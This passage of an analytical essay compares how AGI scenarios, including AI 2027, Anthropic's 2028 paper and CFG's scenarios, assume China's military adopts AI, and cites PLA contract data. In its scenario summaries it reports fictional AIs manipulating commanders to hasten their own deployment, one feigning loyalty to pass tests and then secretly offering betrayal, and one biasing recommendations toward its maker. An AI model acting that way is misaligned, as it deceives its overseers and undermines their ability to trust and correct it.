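# How fast AGI scenarios assume the Chinese military will adopt advanced AI

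## The Chinese military and the stages of adopting AI

AGI scenarios are dated, step-by-step accounts of how artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at or above human level, might arrive and what would follow. A scenario in which the United States and China compete has to assume something about how quickly China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), could put the new AI to use. Some scenarios state a speed, while others only imply one.

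The assumed speed of adoption matters a lot because a destroyer captain can't use an AI model that is still in a laboratory. Somebody has to get the model to the military, pay for it, connect it to other systems and persuade officers to trust it. Adoption is this whole process, from an available AI capability to its routine, trusted use by military units, and the adoption delay is the time it takes. The delay depends partly on what sort of organization the PLA is.

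### Who commands the PLA

The PLA belongs to a party and not to a state. Li (2022), in a brief for the East Asian Institute in Singapore, contrasts it with the armies of liberal democracies, which owe allegiance to a constitution. The PLA pledges allegiance to the Communist Party, and most of its officers are Party members. The principle that "the Party commands the gun" goes back to a conference at Gutian in 1929, as Lim (2026) recounts in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*

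The Central Military Commission, a Party body chaired by Xi Jinping, heads the Chinese military. It once had seven members, but only two active ones remained after the removals reported in AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Xi's reforms of 2015 and 2016 separated the PLA's two chains of command below the commission. NIDS (2022), Japan's defence research institute, describes an operational chain that runs from the commission through five theatre commands to the fighting units, and an administrative chain that runs from the commission through the headquarters of the services (army, navy, air force and rocket force) to the same units. The theatre commands replaced seven military regions. Mulvenon (2022), in testimony to a US congressional commission, quoted Xi's formula, which puts the Central Military Commission in charge of overall affairs and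 the theatre commands in charge of warfare. According to the Asia Society, the services plan, train and equip their forces but have no place in the operational chain.

The people who equip a unit with AI are mostly not the people who will command it in a war. A navy headquarters can buy an excellent system for its ships and still leave the Eastern Theatre Command, which runs the exercises around Taiwan, with a system whose output the air force cannot read. Since April 2024 the Information Support Force, which answers directly to the Central Military Commission and oversees the PLA's networks, has also been involved.

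Authority is also divided within each unit from the regiment upwards, between a commander and a political commissar of equal standing, with a Party committee above them both. According to Lim, a major in the Singapore Army, a standing committee of five or six leading members, usually with the commissar as secretary and the commander as deputy, decides all "major issues", including military ones. The commander then carries out the military decisions and the commissar the political ones. In an emergency the commander may decide alone but must report to the committee afterwards. Lim thinks critics are too quick to call the arrangement a handicap, since most military decisions are not urgent and benefit from a second opinion, but concedes that the definition of an emergency can be too vague for a smooth switch from two commanders to one.

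### What intelligentization means

Chinese military writers divide modernization into three layers. Mechanization gives a force engines, armour, ships and aircraft. Informatization links them through sensors, computers and digital communications. Intelligentization, the newest, means rebuilding the force around AI.

For some time, Chinese officials treated the three layers as a sequence. The government's 2019 defence white paper described AI-driven war as still to come, at a time when the PLA had yet to finish mechanizing. By late 2020, the official policy had changed to developing all three together. The PLA is therefore trying to add AI to a force whose digital infrastructure is unfinished. This could be an advantage if new networks can be designed with AI in mind from the start, or it could delay AI projects until cables and data standards are in place.

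PLA planners intend to use AI mainly for command. According to the Pentagon's yearly report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (US Department of War, 2025), the PLA's core operational concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", calls for a network of sensors, communications and command systems that would find weak points in an opponent's forces and direct every service against them at once, with AI sifting the data. Chinese sources describe similar aims. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers with PLA connections. It finds that the PLA means to use AI to tighten its "kill chains", the steps from spotting a target to hitting it, mainly by connecting information that is now held separately. It also finds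 that many decision-makers are beginning to recognize that connecting this information will be hard and may create new vulnerabilities.

So the PLA's most ambitious plans for AI are for the uses that need the most organizational change, while a simpler use, such as a chatbot that drafts supply reports, needs very little.

### The official target dates

China's leaders have set three public dates for the PLA, and none of them is a deadline for AI.

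The PLA's nearest target date is 2027, the centenary of its founding. The published goal, as the Department of War quotes it, is to "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization" and to speed up the modernization of theory, organization, personnel and weapons. The goal includes no measurable threshold, and China has kept some of its significant requirements unpublished.

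American officials read much more into it. The Department of War tells Congress in a report that China's leaders expect their forces to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. It bases this on three "strategic capabilities" that the PLA has linked to the date: decisive victory, counterbalance against a stronger power, and deterrence of other countries. The report's summary presents the conclusion without qualification, but the chapter behind it includes a "likely" or a "probably" at nearly every step from the Chinese phrases to Taiwan. The interpretation is reasonable but uncertain, and it doesn't address the state of the PLA's software.

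The 2027 goal did not bring the rest of the timetable forward, although many commentators said it did when the Party announced it in October 2020. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *China’s 2027 Goal Marks the PLA’s Centennial, Not an Expedited Military Modernization*, the Party added the goal because the first step of Xi's three-step plan expired in 2020 and needed replacing.

The target date for the PLA to "basically complete" its modernization did change, from mid-century in an earlier plan to 2035, as Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Declares World-Class Ambitions with ‘Strongest Army’ Benchmark* explains. The word "basically" leaves the leadership plenty of room to declare success. The last target is for the PLA to be a "world-class" force by 2049, or "mid-century" in many statements. Liu's *People’s Daily spells out PLA’s mid-century goal* reports an official commentary that uses the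 world's strongest military as the standard, a clear reference to the United States.

This timetable sets no separate date for AI. At a Politburo study session in July 2026, Xi urged the PLA to meet its 2027 goals and, separately, to "gradually" establish an intelligent military system, according to *Xi Focus* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 covers most of the years in which the scenarios take place. In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises to fast-track "unmanned, intelligent combat forces", make more use of data and develop an intelligent military system, but the plan sets no level that the PLA must reach by 2030.

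Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* compares the new plan's defence chapters with those of the two previous plans. The intelligent military system is new, but much of the rest repeats earlier plans, which Tang takes as a sign that earlier reforms fell short. Tang still expects a considerable jump in combat power if the PLA carries out the whole plan, partly because new regulations and the purges make it harder for officers to comply only on paper.

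A scenario in which the PLA uses superhuman AI (AI that outperforms the best people at most intellectual work) by 2028 or 2029 therefore assumes adoption well ahead of China's own schedule. The assumption could still be right, since the schedule predates such AI and governments revise schedules, but the official dates are not evidence for it.

### Four stages of adoption

Suppose a civilian firm in Hangzhou trains a model that identifies warships in satellite images better than any human analyst. Four things have to happen before the PLA has adopted it.

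1. Transfer from civilian developers. The model has to reach people who work for the military, whether through a contract, a university partner or a plain download. Civilian firms and universities lead AI development in China, as elsewhere, so most of what the PLA wants starts outside it.
2. Purchase and installation. A unit has to find the money, choose a supplier, obtain computers and get the model running on a closed military network. A published request for bids marks the start of this stage and is no proof that anybody finished it.
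3. Integration into joint operations, in which army, navy, air, missile and information forces act under one command on shared information. The ship-spotting model is now useful only if it can take in images from one force's satellites and pass positions to another force's missiles, in a format that both can read and quickly enough for the ships not to have moved.
4. Permission to rely on the system. Someone with authority has to let a unit act on the model's output without a roomful of analysts doing the work again. In the PLA that someone may be a Party committee and not just a commander.

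China's five-year plan includes commitments that relate to the first three stages, though its planners do not divide the problem this way. They promise to improve the channel through which the military adopts frontier civilian technology, refine military procurement and improve the joint operations system. For the fourth stage, the plan has only the general rule that the Party keeps "absolute leadership" over the armed forces and that final responsibility rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission. It does not specify how far an officer may trust an AI system under that rule.

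The stages can overlap, so a government that speeds up one stage may not adopt the system any sooner. If transfer takes 2 months, purchase 8, integration 12 and permission 12, the stages take 34 months one after another. If officials test the system and write the rules for its use while engineers are still connecting it, the last two stages run at the same time and the total falls to 22 months. Halving the integration time would then not shorten the total, because the unit would still be waiting for permission.

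Some uses also skip most of a stage. A cyber unit that runs a model on its own computers needs little from the other services, and a logistics office can have an AI draft its paperwork without anyone having to trust it with weapons. The PLA's adoption delay will therefore vary by use, and a single figure only makes sense if it is tied to a specific one.

### The fielding gap

To compare two militaries one needs the date when each country has a capability as well as the delay that follows. The fielding gap combines them:

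Fielding gap = (date China has the capability + China's adoption delay) − (date the United States has the capability + US adoption delay)

If the result is positive, China's forces adopt AI later by that amount of time. If it is negative, they adopt it earlier. The terms can be rearranged as China's lag in models plus the difference between the two adoption delays.

In an invented example, Country A's laboratories reach a capability in January 2028, and its forces take 24 months to adopt it, so they use it routinely from January 2030. Country B's laboratories reach it in April 2028, but its forces take only 12 months, so they use it routinely from April 2029. Country B fields the capability nine months earlier because its laboratories are three months behind but its forces adopt it 12 months faster (3 − 12 = −9).

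If the lag in models stays at three months but Country B's forces need 24 months, the same as their rival, they field the capability three months after their rival does. If they need 36 months, they field it 15 months after. Changing the assumed delay therefore moves the result by two years, from nine months ahead to 15 months behind, whereas doubling the lag in models to six months would move it by three months.

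In the same example, if the delays stay the same from one model to the next, Country A's units always use the AI their laboratories had two years ago. Country B's units use the AI their laboratories had one year ago, which is what Country A's laboratories had 15 months ago. Country B's ships therefore have AI that is nine months ahead of Country A's, even though Country A has the better laboratories. The faster AI improves, the larger the advantage those nine months give Country B.

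Real delays could easily be this long or longer, judging by how the PLA has handled other kinds of change. Its previous generation of operational doctrine dated from 1999, and the capstone document of the next one came out in November 2020. According to the Department of War, PLA leaders complained that they could not make rolling updates in between. A unit can install a new model without waiting for a new manual, but the third and fourth stages change who shares information with whom and who may decide what, which is more like revising doctrine than updating software.

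The delay is also harder to observe than the lag between Chinese and American models. Anyone can estimate that lag for released models by running them on the same tests, but nobody outside the PLA can watch a theatre command decide whether to trust a model. Scenario writers therefore have decent evidence about the lag, which is the smaller of the two, and poor evidence about the delay. The lead in models becomes decisive again if the two countries' delays are nearly equal, or if AI becomes good enough to shrink both delays to a few weeks.

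## What AGI scenarios assume about Chinese military adoption

Scenario writers rarely discuss how long the PLA would take to adopt advanced AI, but readers can usually infer the delay from the time between a Chinese laboratory reaching a capability and Chinese military units having it. This delay ranges from a few weeks to more than a year. The writers also disagree about whether the PLA would adopt AI faster than the US military, and some never raise the question.

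### When a lead in models counts as a military lead

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, leaves out military adoption. Aschenbrenner argued that whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive military advantage, and he compared a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's edge over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He considered China a serious contender because it could steal American algorithms and model weights (the trained parameters of a model) and, once its leaders decided to mobilize, outbuild the United States in power stations and data centres.

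All of this mobilization is for building AI, which is a different task from getting the PLA to use it. Aschenbrenner in effect assumes that the Chinese and American militaries would take equally long to adopt AI. That assumption is fairly harmless if the American lead is two years, because the PLA would have to adopt AI two years faster than the US military to cancel that lead. Later scenarios assume leads of only two or three months, which a much smaller difference in adoption speed could cancel.

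### AI 2027 before the story splits

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is the most detailed of the later scenarios. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, from mid-2025 into the 2030s. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee of company managers and government officials votes on whether to keep using a model that may be working against its makers. OpenBrain keeps using the model in the "race" ending, while in the "slowdown" ending it stops and builds safer models first.

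Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of this guesswork. They explained in a note added to the web edition of *AI 2027* in November 2025 that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later. They also thought AI could plausibly improve up to five times faster or slower than in their version of 2027, but they give no such range for how fast armies adopt it.

China starts from a weak position. In mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute (the computing power needed to train and run models), partly from smuggled chips, and DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. China's leader then begins to merge the country's AI researchers into one collective under DeepCent and sends most new chips to a single site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model. By August China's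 share of compute has fallen to 10%, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies combined, but DeepCent is only two months behind. In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind by November.

The American military adopts AI slowly at first. In late 2026 the Pentagon starts contracting OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research, but "the bureaucracy and DOD procurement process" slow integration, even though the contract has a high-priority rating and a form that lets officials skip many of the usual purchasing rules. In August 2027 American command networks still lack the newest models. The armed forces have tried older models for data analysis and surveillance, and there are "many exciting plans" for more.

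AI 2027 has no matching passage about China. It describes in some detail how DeepCent gets its chips, electricity, researchers and stolen weights, but not how the PLA buys a model, connects it to anything or decides to trust it. The omission is more noticeable because DeepCent has cut the Tianwan site's outside connections to keep American hackers out, so someone would have to carry the models to military networks or give the PLA a secure line in. Kokotajlo and colleagues do address this problem for the American side, where, in December 2027, separate computer clusters run copies of OpenBrain's model for classified work.

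AI 2027 puts 60% of China's AI compute at Tianwan in August 2027, with DeepCent using another 15% elsewhere for less sensitive work. That leaves at most a quarter for everyone else, and the scenario does not assign any of it to the PLA. If the PLA wanted AI in thousands of units, it would have to compete for chips with the researchers trying to catch up with OpenBrain.

AI 2027 more likely leaves out PLA procurement problems because of where it is set than because it assumes there are none. Most of the story takes place in San Francisco and Washington, and its scenes in Beijing tend to mirror what has just happened in America. In August 2027, for example, officials in Washington wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattacks. China reaches many of the same conclusions, including that "small differences in AI capabilities today mean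 critical gaps in military capability tomorrow". This repeats Aschenbrenner's simplification, which is less likely to hold here because the lead is much shorter.

### The race ending implies a delay of about a year

In the race ending, OpenBrain starts using a vastly superhuman researcher, Agent-5, in November 2027. DeepCent-2, its Chinese counterpart, is "mildly superhuman" in early 2028. Agent-5 then persuades American commanders that China is using DeepCent's models to build new drones, hypersonic missiles and missile interceptors, and to prepare an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. The commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and speed up Agent-5's deployment. The scenario covers the Chinese side in a single sentence, in which AIs in Beijing make the same argument.

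Both governments set up special economic zones where AI acts as central planner without the usual red tape. Robot production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 both countries are "bristling with new weapons", including insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers and bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones.

Kokotajlo and colleagues never state an adoption delay for China, but their dates suggest about a year. If "early 2028" means January to March, and the new weapons are in place in the first half of 2029, the PLA goes from mildly superhuman AI to mass fielding in 9 to 18 months.

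The fielding gap also needs an American delay. Agent-5 arrives in November 2027, and a Chinese lag of three months puts DeepCent's equivalent in February 2028, which fits the text. If both countries finish arming in January 2029, the American delay is 14 months and the Chinese delay is 11:

Fielding gap = 3 + (11 − 14) = 0 months

Taken literally, the scenario has the PLA adopting AI three months faster than the US military, which cancels DeepCent's lag. But if the PLA needs 14 months, as the US military does, China finishes in April 2029, three months after the US. The text fits both readings because it describes the two arsenals together without giving a month. Equal delays seem the more natural reading, since both militaries hear the same arguments and get the same kind of economic zone.

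Most of this year is spent on hardware, because engineers have to design the weapons, convert factories, mass-produce the weapons and deliver them. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore justify such a fast build-up mainly by arguing that factories would work quickly. They compare it to the conversion of civilian industry in the Second World War, but expect it to go faster because superhuman AIs would direct every step, staying in contact with each supplier and instructing each worker. They also cite a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the normal time, although they take it "with a massive grain of salt".

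If all of that is right, it explains how a drone gets built in 2028, but an army also has to connect the drone to its other forces and decide who may launch it. Of the four stages of adoption, nationalization accounts for transfer, the economic zones account for purchase, and fear of the other side accounts for permission. Nothing explains integration into joint operations. For the PLA to be ready in a year, integration and permission must take very little time or run entirely in parallel with production.

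The plot depends on this assumption. If the PLA took three years, and the US military still took 14 months, the fielding gap would be 3 + (36 − 14) = 25 months. China would finish arming in February 2031, after the AIs in this ending have killed almost everyone. The 2029 agreement to stop the arms build-up would also look different, because only the US would have much of a new arsenal to give up, though China could still bargain with its old nuclear weapons.

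A delay also leaves a country with a smaller robot economy than its rival's. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the robot economy in these zones would double in about a year on its own, and faster with help from the human economy. If both countries' zones start at the same size and double every year, a country that begins three months late has about 84% of its rival's capacity at any given moment, and one that begins 25 months late has less than a quarter. China's larger manufacturing base could offset some of this gap, but the story does not include such an advantage.

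### The slowdown ending implies a delay of about four months

The delay is even shorter in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain gives up its lead to build safer models, and by December 2027 the two countries' AIs are about equally capable. In February 2028 OpenBrain's Safer-3 is better than top human experts at nearly every intellectual task, and DeepCent-1 is close behind, speeding up AI research 150-fold compared with 200-fold for Safer-3. Both countries announce their special economic zones. By June, Chinese AIs "have been integrated into their military" and are advising the government.

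That is four months from when DeepCent's models were roughly as good as the best people. This figure is again an inference, and one could argue for a shorter one, because DeepCent-2, the model China's negotiators use in June, is new. The PLA probably installed an older model first and then replaced it, and replacing a model would be much quicker than starting from nothing.

The four-month and one-year figures are compatible because they measure different things. By June 2028 the PLA has put AI into the forces it already has, but the new robot armies on both sides are still much smaller than the human ones. Mass fielding like that in the race ending would take longer here too. Because factories account for so much of the year, four months is the better guide to what Kokotajlo and colleagues assume about the PLA as an organization.

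This ending is also the only part of *AI 2027* that explains how China comes to trust AI with military work. DeepCent and the Party "didn't fully trust their AIs initially", but the AIs became superhuman at everything, including persuasion, and had time to prove their worth and supply "mountains of convincing evidence of their trustworthiness". American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be loyal and offer tests. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests. DeepCent-2 passes, and a month later it secretly offers to betray China.

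Permission does appear as a stage, but superhuman AI completes it for the humans within a few months, because it argues better than any officer who doubts it. This is a coherent reason for a short delay, but it applies only once the AI is already superhuman and the people who decide already listen to it.

The scenario again treats the speed of adoption as a government's decision in February 2028, when Safer-3 sets out the President's options. It warns that China will gain an overwhelming advantage if America keeps its AIs "bottled up" while China deploys its own aggressively in its military and economy. By then the scenario no longer mentions the bureaucracy that slowed the Pentagon in 2026, and it never describes anything comparable slowing the PLA. Real governments have often failed to adopt things as quickly as they wanted, so the assumption requires superhuman AI to overcome many obstacles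 that presidents and general secretaries cannot remove by decree.

### Claims that China would adopt AI faster

Other writers expect the PLA to have an advantage. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* for strict American limits on chip sales to China. He was responding to the release of R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek that came close to the best American models on some tasks.

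Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would certainly have the chips. If China got them too, both countries would have such AI, but they might not stay level for long. Even at parity, Amodei thought it likely that China "could direct more talent, capital, and focus to military applications". Together with its industrial base and "military-strategic advantages", this could help China take a commanding lead.

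At parity there is no lag in models, so the fielding gap is the difference between the two adoption delays. But Amodei's claim is about the amount of effort, not how long adoption would take. A government can double the number of engineers on military AI and get twice as many projects without finishing each one any faster. Extra money would help most with purchase and installation, and much less with a theatre command whose services do not share data or a Party committee that does not want to delegate. The claim is more convincing about quantity, because a country with more factories and more willingness to use them for weapons could field more AI-equipped drones even if it fielded the first one later.

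Amodei also offers no evidence about the PLA. The remark is one step in an argument about export controls, and the essay's main conclusion does not depend on it, since chips would matter even if the two militaries adopted AI equally quickly.

More than a year later, in May 2026, Amodei's company Anthropic published the policy paper *2028* (2026). It says that when a model reaches a new capability in autonomous targeting, finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms, the regime that controls the model "can put it onto the field in weeks, not years". This is the shortest delay in any of these texts and the only one stated outright.

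The claim has little support. Just before making it, Anthropic points out that the PLA is already procuring Chinese commercial models, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with cyberattacks. But these purchases don't show how long military units take to start relying on a model.

The three examples also differ greatly in what they require. A cyber unit with a model that finds software vulnerabilities can start using it the same day. Anthropic's real example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find vulnerabilities and chain them together without help. Anthropic warns that China would have had first access if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first. Autonomous targeting, by contrast, needs sensors, weapons, a data link between them and someone's permission to fire.

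The claim's plausibility also depends heavily on what "onto the field" means. A new model is on the field once one brigade takes it to an exercise, but routine, trusted use could still be years away. The claim is plausible for cyber operations and trials, but much less so for a whole force.

Anthropic then describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and leads China in AI capabilities by 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and a national push for adoption has succeeded. China can then deploy its slightly weaker AI "more advantageously" in its economy and armed forces, which shifts the balance of power in its favor.

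The formula shows what the second version requires. Take three months for the lag and one month for the PLA's delay, to stand for "a few months" and "weeks". If American forces also adopt in one month, they are first by three months:

Fielding gap = 3 + (1 − 1) = 3 months

If American forces need a year, China is first by eight months:

Fielding gap = 3 + (1 − 12) = −8 months

China comes out ahead only if American forces take more than four months to adopt advanced AI. If China's advantage comes from being first, "weeks, not years" can't apply to both militaries. Anthropic doesn't say how long the American delay is. To explain the imbalance, the paper cites Beijing's "AI+" programme, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy and the state, but the programme is more a reason to expect effort than speed.

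Slow adoption by the US military would also erode the American lead in the favourable version. If China is 12 months behind in AI, and its military takes one month to adopt a new capability while the US military takes 12, American forces will have that capability only one month before Chinese forces do. On these assumptions, faster adoption by the Pentagon would matter about as much as the chip controls. Anthropic calls for faster adoption in democracies, but its three specific recommendations are about other things: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and support for exports of American AI.

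Anthropic has a commercial interest in the chip controls and limits on model access, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. That doesn't make the claim about adoption within weeks false, but the claim makes a narrow Chinese lag sound more dangerous, and it comes with no example of a military adopting a new AI capability that fast.

### Scenarios in which bureaucracy slows both sides

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives more attention to friction. It has five scenarios that begin in mid-2025, each with two endings, and several mention military adoption.

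In the "Big AI" scenario, China trails by more than a year in early 2027 because it lacks chips. AI agents have changed business but are "not yet militarily decisive". Both blocs recognize that bureaucracy makes it hard for governments to adopt the agents. Beijing invests heavily but does not start an arms race.

In "Diplomacy", both governments want offensive military AI in 2026, but neither manages to set up a streamlined programme, partly because the companies keep their best models for internal use and the two defence departments do not know what those models can do. Without that knowledge, they cannot begin transfer, the first stage of adoption. CFG applies this explanation to both countries, although the Party's hold over Chinese companies might make the problem less severe in China. Doubts about reliability add to the delay. In an American trial of an AI for logistics and targeting,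 auditors discover that it keeps recommending strategies that favour the company that made it.

CFG also links the speed of adoption to how good the AI is. In "Plateau", where progress stalls, fitting AI into complex business processes "takes years, not months", almost the reverse of Anthropic's phrase, because companies have to customize it, review its security and train their staff. In "Take-off", where AI improves itself, agents spread faster than any earlier technology because they use the same software as the people they assist and need neither physical installation nor retraining. Both passages are about civilian work, and a closed military network is harder for an agent to adapt to. Even so, an organization has to change less to use an AI that can adapt to it.

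The scenario closest to *AI 2027* is "Arms race", in which China pools its AI companies in a state-backed consortium, steals the weights of several American models and has fully caught up by June 2027. Chinese leaders keep the stolen models out of military operations because they worry about data poisoning, meaning that someone could have planted hidden flaws in a model through its training data. They use the stolen models only to speed up the training of their own. *AI 2027* includes no such precaution after the theft of Agent-2, though it seems a sensible one. Stealing a model may quickly close the lag in laboratories, but the PLA may still have to wait for a Chinese model it can trust.

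In one of CFG's two endings, Chinese troops land on Taiwan in August 2028, and by then "command structures on both sides have been largely automated". Retaliatory strikes start within seconds, with minimal human oversight. The dates imply that the PLA automates most of its command within 14 months of reaching parity in models in June 2027, including the time to train a model of its own.

The assumption in "Arms race" that the Chinese military hands much of its command to AI is in some ways bolder than the year in *AI 2027*. Using AI for command requires more organizational change than any other use, and "Arms race" does not explain how the theatre commands, the services and the Party committees come to give up so much of their say. The scenario gives China real strengths in drone hardware, manufacturing capacity and electricity, but these do not help a headquarters delegate decisions.

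When these writers describe specific obstacles inside a military, they usually describe American ones: the Pentagon's procurement process, the absence of new models from its command networks, and the biased targeting system. For the Chinese military, they mention only bureaucracy in general terms, the fear of poisoned models, and, in one sentence, initial distrust. This must be partly because audits, hearings and a free press make the Pentagon's troubles public, while the PLA's mostly are not. A writer who includes only the visible obstacles will unintentionally make the PLA look quicker than it is.

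The table compares the texts. Only Anthropic states a delay; the other figures are inferred from the dates in each story.

| Scenario or essay | Date | Chinese adoption delay | Reason given | PLA and US military treated alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | No figure; a lead in AI counts as a military lead | Superintelligence is decisive | Yes, by implication |
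| Amodei | January 2025 | No figure | China could put more talent, capital and focus into military uses | No, China has the advantage |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | April 2025 | About a year from mildly superhuman AI to mass fielding | AI runs the factories, governments waive red tape, each side fears the other | Yes from 2028; before that only the Pentagon has visible delays |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | April 2025 | About four months until AI is part of the existing forces | AIs prove their worth and persuade their users | Mostly; only China's initial distrust is described |
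| CFG, "Big AI" and "Diplomacy" | Story begins in mid-2025 | Slow, no figure | Bureaucracy, poor information flow, doubts about reliability | Yes |
| CFG, "Arms race" | Story begins in mid-2025 | At most 14 months from parity in models to largely automated command | State-led effort and fear of losing; distrust of stolen models adds time | Mostly; only China has to avoid stolen models |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | "Weeks, not years" (stated) | The regime controls the model; the PLA already buys commercial AI | No, China adopts faster in the second scenario |

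## Military-civil fusion and the claim that an authoritarian state adopts faster

Amodei thinks China could put more people and money into military AI than the United States, and Anthropic imagines a Chinese push for adoption that succeeds, but neither explains why one-party rule would make an army quicker. The obvious explanation is that the Party can give civilian companies orders, while an American president has to persuade them, pay them and wait for Congress. Written out as an argument, this authoritarian speed advantage needs four premises:

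1. The Party can direct civilian firms and universities to do military work.
2. Those firms and universities deliver products that military units can use.
3. The PLA buys the products quickly.
4. The United States cannot match this.

The argument fails if any of the four premises is false. Power over companies helps little if the army takes two years to sign a contract, and quick contracts give no advantage over a rival that signs them just as quickly. The premises also cover only transfer and purchase, so someone could accept all four and still think the PLA will need years to connect its AI systems across the services or to let officers rely on them.

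### How military-civil fusion developed

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms, universities and technology into military work. It grew out of a 1978 policy under which Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods, to help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, 2025). Hu Jintao, then president, introduced the term military-civil fusion in 2007. *Beyond Fusion* (Tobin, Goldman and Kurata, 2024) notes that few people in the United States paid attention.

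Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015, and a central commission to manage it followed in 2017. Eye on China's *Lost in Conversion* describes the aim as "spin on", which means bringing civilian inventions into the PLA. This is the reverse of spin-off, in which military technology finds civilian uses, as when satellite navigation came to guide civilian drivers.

Chinese officials now seldom use the term "military-civil fusion" in public. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, attributes this to the trouble the term caused in relations with Washington, and argues that Beijing dropped the name but kept the strategy. In *Back to the Future*, Cheung (2025) describes national strategic integration, a very ambitious programme meant to tie the civilian and military economies together across many technologies and help the PLA meet its 2027 goal. Cheung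 calls it "opaque and still in its infancy". That is a slow start for a policy that people cite as proof of authoritarian speed, given that Hu's announcement came 18 years earlier. But Cheung also sees growing evidence that China's defence industry is working at a wartime pace.

### How a civilian firm comes to work for the PLA

Much of military-civil fusion looks like ordinary government contracting. A PLA unit publishes a request for proposals, companies and universities bid, and the unit announces the winner. The sums are often small, but McFaul and colleagues give several reasons for firms to bid anyway. A supplier that does well on a public contract can get access to invitation-only contracts that are not made public. Military work can also have higher margins than civilian work, where competition is stiffer, and registered military suppliers get subsidies and a better reputation.

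Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, is close to what the policy's designers had in mind. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, who had helped design two fighter jets, founded it in 2016. The regional governments of Fujian and Guangxi then invested heavily in it. Tengden later sold its TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The PLA used to buy complete weapons systems only from state-owned companies, and this sale is one of the first known exceptions.

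Universities take part in much the same way. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of seven universities with close military ties, are at the centre and are overseen by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One of them, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, won 33 AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, including one for almost $700,000 to design and verify an algorithm. Civilian universities also bid, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts, Tsinghua University seven and East China Normal University five. One of East China Normal's contracts was for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings, even though an Australian research institute had rated the university's defence connections as low risk.

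### Who wins the AI contracts

These figures come from a dataset that McFaul and colleagues built at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They defined "AI-related" broadly, to include not only language and vision models but also autonomous vehicles, virtual reality, logistics systems and data collection. In the dataset, 3,789 organizations appear as bidders and 1,560 won at least one contract.

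After crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies, McFaul and colleagues sorted the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and nontraditional vendors. They use the last term for firms that do not report being state-owned, though some of these almost certainly have less visible ties to the state.

| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Total value of contracts with a published price | Average value | Share of recorded bids that won |
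|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 63% |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 61% |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 61% |

These numbers could be a sign that fusion is succeeding or that little has changed. Nontraditional vendors make up more than 70% of the repeat winners and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of these firms were founded after 2010, and most are small. But state-owned enterprises received about 63% of the money, and 11 of the 15 most successful organizations were state-owned or had long-standing defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group, a state conglomerate that makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts. iFlytek Digital, which has close links to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, was the only nontraditional vendor to win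 at least 20. Its contracts included a translation system and a decision-support tool.

The similar success rates are surprising because state-owned companies used to win nearly every contract. The rates are also the least reliable numbers in the table, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids and so omits the losses of a small firm that regularly finishes fifth.

The total value of these contracts is also small. About three-quarters of the notices give a price, and those contracts add up to $535.5 million over two years, or roughly $256,000 each. China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. The total is a minimum, because the data excludes secret contracts, which could be far larger. Still, the visible contracts look more like many experiments than an army re-equipping itself with AI.

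### Whether the Party directs firms or attracts them

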